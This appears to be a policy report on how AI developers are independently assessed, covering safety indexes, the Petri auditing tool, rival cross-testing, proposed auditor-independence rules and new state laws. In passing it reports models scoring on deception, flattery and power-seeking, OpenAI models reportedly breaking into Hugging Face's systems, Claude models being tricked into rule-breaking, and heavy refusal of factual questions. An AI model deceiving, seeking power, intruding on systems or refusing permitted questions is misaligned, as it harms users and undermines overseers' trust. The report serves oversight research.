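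*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and a safety test is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it the testers did. The institute's reviewers credited the leading developers with testing versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. They described xAI's elicitation as weak and noted that the company published no results on whether its model could carry out AI research.

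The reviewers also found omissions shared by nearly all the companies. None had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the AI's help and others without it, which shows how much difference the model makes. Almost none had commissioned an independent review of their own safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. Employees, and any internal systems the model could reach, were therefore exposed to it before outside testing was complete.

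External testers do not fully solve the problem of self-declaration. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their testers, a small-scale version of the issuer-pays model, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. For the 2026 edition, the institute sensibly began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each tester, but the answers are also self-declared.

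Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 evaluations from other sources. Developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously, but they could not find out where the training data came from or how much training cost, because only the developer had those records. Better outside testing can therefore replace only part of a system card.

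The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores companies on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover how companies build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, compared with an average of 58 in May 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the fall in the average overstates how much more secretive any one company became. However, some companies they had graded before, including Meta and Mistral, did score much lower.

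IBM's score of 95 reflects how much the company discloses and provides very little evidence about whether its models are safer than OpenAI's. A company with a weaker model has fewer commercial secrets to protect, so it risks less by revealing how the model works. The researchers also have a mild stake, since academics would like to use the information they ask companies to release. But a count of disclosures is far easier to check than an opinion about safety culture, because anyone can look for the missing document.

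### Developers that grade their rivals

Some developers also test one another's models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, holds long simulated conversations with the model under test. The auditor may play a user who wants help with a crime, or invent a company whose wrongdoing the model discovers. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery and attempts to gain power.

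Anthropic ran Petri, a tool it had designed, on 14 models from several developers, using 111 starting scenarios it had chosen. Anthropic's models also served as judges. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out as the least risky, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Bansal and Maini's small experiment with GPT-4o and Claude as judges suggests that the choice of judge could make a bigger difference than a narrow lead.

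Anthropic had used earlier versions of Petri to assess its own models before the release, so it had more opportunity than its rivals to find and correct the behaviour that Petri detects. Even if the judge were unbiased, Anthropic would have an advantage, like a carmaker that designs for a known crash test. New scenarios written outside Anthropic would reduce this advantage.

Anthropic published Petri's code and scenarios, so OpenAI or a university can repeat the test with a different judge, an advantage that system cards usually lack. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 swapped places when GPT-5 was the judge, readers would know that Petri can't tell which of the two should rank higher. If every judge put the same models at the bottom, this objection mostly wouldn't apply to the lower part of the ranking.

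In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could test the models themselves. They published their results that August. Neither company presented the findings as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models much better.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it found too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at choosing which instructions to follow when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules, but that in some tests they were easier than o3 to trick into breaking their rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions,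 while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

Anthropic's praise of o3 is the most convincing part, because Anthropic loses a selling point if customers learn that o3 is at least as well behaved as Claude, and so had no commercial reason to invent that result. Criticism of a rival needs more checking, but rivals are well placed to find real faults. They have skilled staff and expensive equipment, and they know from their own failures where to look. LG's competitors were useful in a similar way when they complained about its refrigerators.

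When rival developers test each other's models, their choice of tests can also distort which faults they find. A test that Anthropic developed while studying Claude will be good at finding Claude's mistakes, and may miss a failure peculiar to GPT. This can make the tester's own model look worse than it is, the opposite of the usual bias. But the tester may already have trained its model to avoid those mistakes. The choice of scoring can also favour one side. In the refusal results, Claude's caution helps it when wrong answers are penalised, and o3's willingness to guess helps it when correct answers are counted.

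Two companies that test each other repeatedly may also become lenient. Because each will soon publish an assessment of the other's models, both could gain by keeping the worst findings private. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025, and both published some unflattering results. A third party that held copies of all the test results before publication would make such a bargain difficult.

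Access is less secure between rivals than between a regulator and a company. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. But a developer that can withdraw access at any time has some influence over what a rival is willing to publish about it.

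### Few later outcomes to check the grades against

No outcome data support safety ratings of AI developers the way road-death data support crash ratings. No published study appears to have tested whether companies with low grades on the AI Safety Index, or models with poor results in Petri, went on to cause more harm.

A first test would compare the grades from one edition with the number of serious incidents at each company afterwards. Earlier incidents would have to be excluded because the current harms domain already includes them. The count would also have to be adjusted for use, because a chatbot with a billion users will appear in more lawsuits than one with a million, even if it is much safer per conversation. With only nine companies, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.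 Combining several editions would add data, though the same companies recur in each.

AILuminate and Petri could be tested this way sooner, because they grade models, and there are many more models than companies. Researchers could compare a model's score with the rate of harmful answers in a random sample of real conversations. Developers have the records of those conversations and would have to let someone else examine them without compromising users' privacy.

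In the existential safety domain, the most important outcome is a loss of human control, and if that happened, it would be too late to use it to improve the next edition of the index. Reviewers can only judge whether a company's plan is plausible, and informed people disagree about that.

It is easier to observe whether a company keeps the promises that earned it credit. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached specified danger levels. These four companies have the highest overall scores in the 2026 index. The finding shows that a published commitment can lose much of its value within a few years, so an index that gives credit for commitments should check later whether companies have kept them. It doesn't show that the ranking is in reverse order, because companies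 that never made a pledge had none to break.

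## Rules proposed for independent assessment of AI developers

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a staff member to work inside Anthropic for three weeks and look for gaps in how the company monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first *embedded assessment* of an AI developer, in which outsiders get roughly the access of an employee. The assessment found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

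In September both developers promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers still control the terms of such arrangements. Several groups have proposed rules that would change this, most of them taken from older trades. The evidence from those trades supports some of the rules much better than others.

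### What the proposals require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a minimum standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an assessor needs enough time and computing power, freedom to put any question to the model and preferably a view of its internals. The assessor must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, sometimes accepts money to cover its costs and discloses whether it has done so.

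*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, so audits today can't do this.

Kalkar and colleagues want licensed *independent verification organisations*, which would check a particular AI system against set requirements.

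| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The developer or other funders | Developer and assessor, by agreement | Near-final model, also without safety filters on request | Assessor's own report; developer can't remove bad results |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer, until alternatives exist | The developer, under standard terms meant to prevent shopping | Internal systems, records and staff | Redacted or summary version; full report to the board |
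| Kalkar and colleagues | All covered companies, through a compulsory fund | The fund's administrator | Whatever an approved plan requires | Public statement; full report to the company and the oversight body |

The people who proposed these rules have a stake in them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and Kalkar and colleagues also work for organisations that evaluate AI. Some of their employers could gain if developers had to undergo more assessments, which is a reason to check each rule against outside evidence.

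### Choosing and paying the assessor

Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, companies would pay into the fund but could not choose who assessed them. Qualified organisations would bid for each job, and a committee would select one. The best evidence for taking this choice away from the rated party is the Gujarat trial, in which the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them. But those plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial does not isolate the effect of removing the choice. Its auditors were also measuring smoke and waste water, whereas much of an AI assessment is judgement.

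The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite are weaker, because the pooled fees pay for a review of the first assessment, which the interested party still arranges. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Drug makers' fees support the Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials, but the makers commonly sponsor the trials themselves, and Oostrom found that drugs looked better in trials their makers sponsored.

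Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that developers would start through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. This would be quicker than waiting for legislation, but developers could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board needs more money from Meta to continue after that.

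Even a compulsory fund would leave developers some influence over who assesses them. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a company object to an assessor that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills. If only three organisations qualify and a developer gets two of them disqualified, it has in effect chosen the third.

SecureBio, Kalkar and colleagues and the Illinois audit law all reject fees that depend on the result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, paying a rating agency in advance stops it from inflating grades. But this rule is much less effective if the developer chooses next year's assessor. An assessor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes for five more years of work stands to lose $10 million if the developer replaces it, even though no single payment depends on a finding. The reluctance of credit rating agencies to downgrade profitable clients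 suggests that the prospect of future fees affects ratings.

Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more faults, which would push assessors to be too harsh. Assessors would instead earn their fee by completing the stages of an agreed plan. That removes the reward for pleasing the developer but doesn't reward thoroughness. In Gujarat, auditors reported much more pollution once their pay began to depend on matching the back-checks. A similar bonus could work for AI tests that two teams can run in the same way, such as counting how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it would not suit opinions about a company's safety plan.

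### Other business, shares and former employers

Kalkar and colleagues would bar assessors from selling advice to the companies they assess, including advice on fixing the faults they find. Evidence from finance directly supports this rule, since Indian rating agencies gave higher grades to their consulting clients. Strausz warns, however, that a ban can backfire because it removes income that an auditor would lose in a scandal. The issue is already practical, because in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company, to build an evaluation practice.

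Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance that people should not assess a developer if they or their close relatives own shares in it. Studies found that Moody's and the ESG rater KLD both favoured companies that shared a large owner with them. This evidence supports the rule only indirectly, because it concerns the raters' shareholders and not their analysts' own investments. Many experts own shares in AI developers, and the rule still lets them assess developers in which they hold no shares. But an expert who owns Anthropic shares then has a reason to be harsh when assessing OpenAI, because the two companies compete.

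*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors, in either direction. This rule is supported by analogy, since the Gujarat trial and the energy-label re-tests did not examine people who made such moves. Research by Moore and colleagues on unconscious bias suggests that these ties matter, but it did not test whether a delay weakens them. Charnock and colleagues recommend waiting periods for a different purpose, to stop evaluators from carrying a developer's secrets to a competitor.

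### Disclosure and repeat tests

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every AI evaluation come with a standard record of the auditor's identity, the scope and methods, the auditor's access and other resources, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. Most of the existing reports the study examined left out the auditors' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

The experience of the Indian rating agencies suggests that disclosure alone is a weak remedy. Disclosure mainly helps people who want to check for bias. If several hundred audit cards recorded who paid and when, researchers could see whether a developer's results from an assessor improved after it began paying that assessor, compared with its results from other assessors.

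Repeat testing has the strongest support of these rules, at least for measurements. Gujarat's back-checks exposed false readings, and the re-tests that came with Energy Star's move to third-party certification still find products that should lose the label. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for repeat assessments that neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto. The oversight body would also review some assessments at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. It should publish the results of the random and selected reviews separately, since the selected cases are a poor guide to the rest.

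Random review deters less when each assessor does only a few jobs. If the oversight body reviews one assessment in five, an organisation that does three assessments carelessly has a 51% chance that none of them is reviewed. A Gujarat auditor with dozens of readings was much less likely to avoid review. Because there are so few large AI developers, repeating part of every assessment would be more sensible.

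A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can test the same version as the first. If both teams use the same flawed method, though, they will probably make the same error. SecureBio guards against one such flaw by keeping some of its test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio has shared than on the private ones, it may have learned the shared questions in training.

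Kalkar and colleagues also propose testing evaluators by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. The idea comes from forensic laboratories. No one appears to have tried it on AI assessors, so for now the case for it also rests on analogy.

### Dependence through access

Gujarat's back-checkers could visit a plant unannounced and take a sample, but an assessor can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer supplies it. An assessor who takes no money from a developer can therefore still depend on it for access. In the inequality f > qV, f can represent next year's access as well as next year's fee.

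Adan and colleagues analyse this dependence by distinguishing *design authority*, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. In the 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa that they examined, from 2022 to 2025, African teams that had design authority without full infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. For example, the African research community behind Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, designed its own evaluation but accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces and used free credits from OpenAI. The two highly independent projects, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, controlled their own resources.

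Twelve projects are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions account for part of the pattern, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, because neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running the models in three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the institutes leading it ran and scored them.

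A right to information would make assessors less dependent on developers. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant every request unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on disputes. They would also let an assessor report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not earn a pass by withholding documents. Even public auditors can have trouble getting information. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm, and the agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

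Technology can help when a developer and an evaluator each want to keep information from the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training on them or preparing for them, but it does not give the evaluator a right to return for further testing.

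Charnock and colleagues favour placing assessors permanently inside the developer, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. Those examples show that outsiders can work on site for years, but the inspectors are government officials, and the companies don't decide whether to invite them back. A permanent presence also creates the long ties that rotation is meant to prevent, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the developer periodically review its findings.

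### Too few assessors, secrecy and cost

Each independence rule shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool is already small, and that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' staff. They propose training, professional certificates and grants for new organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia or hire specialists for parts of a job. In Gujarat, the better-paid scheme attracted more auditors than it needed, but they already knew how to measure pollution. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators, so higher fees alone would take longer to enlarge the pool.

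Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security experts they hire to attack their systems. However, the usual protections can make an assessor's evidence harder to check. If the assessor has to read documents on the developer's premises and can't keep copies, a second assessor has to go back to the developer to see them.

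Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost a covered company less than 1% of its annual revenue. Staff time may be the greater burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Circumstances differ, but if developers decide when an assessment is appropriate, they can choose to invite outsiders only when they expect a good result. The published results would then be better than is typical of the industry, even if every assessor was honest.

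### What the law requires

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). California and New York already required these companies to publish safety information, but not to hire an auditor.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside assessment | Choice of assessor |
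|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Compulsory every year for large developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; effective January 2027 | Voluntary, by state-approved organisations | Whoever wants the assessment |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | Voluntary | From up to five organisations the state selects |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Compulsory every six months | From federally licensed organisations |
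| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use | Expected of companies that sign the code | The developer |

The audit rules in the text from the Illinois General Assembly are close to the issuer-pays model, because the developer chooses its auditor and may pay it. The rules forbid the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and they ban payment that depends on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the report must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The rules do not require auditor rotation, a waiting period or a repeat test, and they do not explicitly ban consulting.

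The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires each large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework, much as Froot Loops met the sugar limit for a Smart Choices tick.

The developer also publishes the report. It has 30 days to do so and may redact trade secrets and material that affects security if it describes and justifies the redactions. The state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy. Under SecureBio's rules, by contrast, the assessor says whether redactions affect its conclusions.

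Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. A trial is a sensible way to find faults early, but it also lets a developer see how strict an auditor is before hiring it for the first audit the developer must publish. Failing to commission an audit carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so a developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay it.

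California's law creates a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the California State Senate. The agency will approve verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Such rules can keep out unqualified assessors, but developers can still choose the most lenient of those that remain.

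Europe's AI Act doesn't explicitly require audits of developers' evaluations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Under the code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are to give external evaluators free access. Signatories must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators take part, according to Charnock and colleagues, but the developer still selects them.

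The European Commission may get stronger powers. Comments by the Future of Life Institute (2026) describe draft rules under which the Commission's access for evaluations could include a model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Of these measures, this one comes closest to addressing Adan and colleagues' concern, because the access would not depend on a developer's goodwill.

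### When an assessment becomes a licence

A seal that brings legal benefits can be worth buying even if nobody learns anything from it. Connecticut's scheme lets a verified company use its verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This makes a favourable assessment more valuable to the developer, which raises f. A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verification organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless assessor would have less to lose. Together, these measures would weaken the incentive to be accurate.

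Bond ratings offer some evidence of this danger. Behr and colleagues found that new Moody's ratings became less reliable after a 1975 US rule meant companies needed a rating from a recognised agency, whether or not it was accurate.

Kalkar and colleagues propose treating an assessment as evidence for regulators and courts rather than as a verdict, and limiting it to one version of a system and one use. *Frontier AI Auditing* would make findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. These limits would prevent a company from using an old seal to defend a new model, but a court might still give a current seal too much weight. Connecticut could check for this problem by comparing later complaints about verified systems with complaints about similar unverified ones. Careful companies are probably more likely to volunteer for verification, so it would be a bad sign for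 the seal if verified systems did no better.
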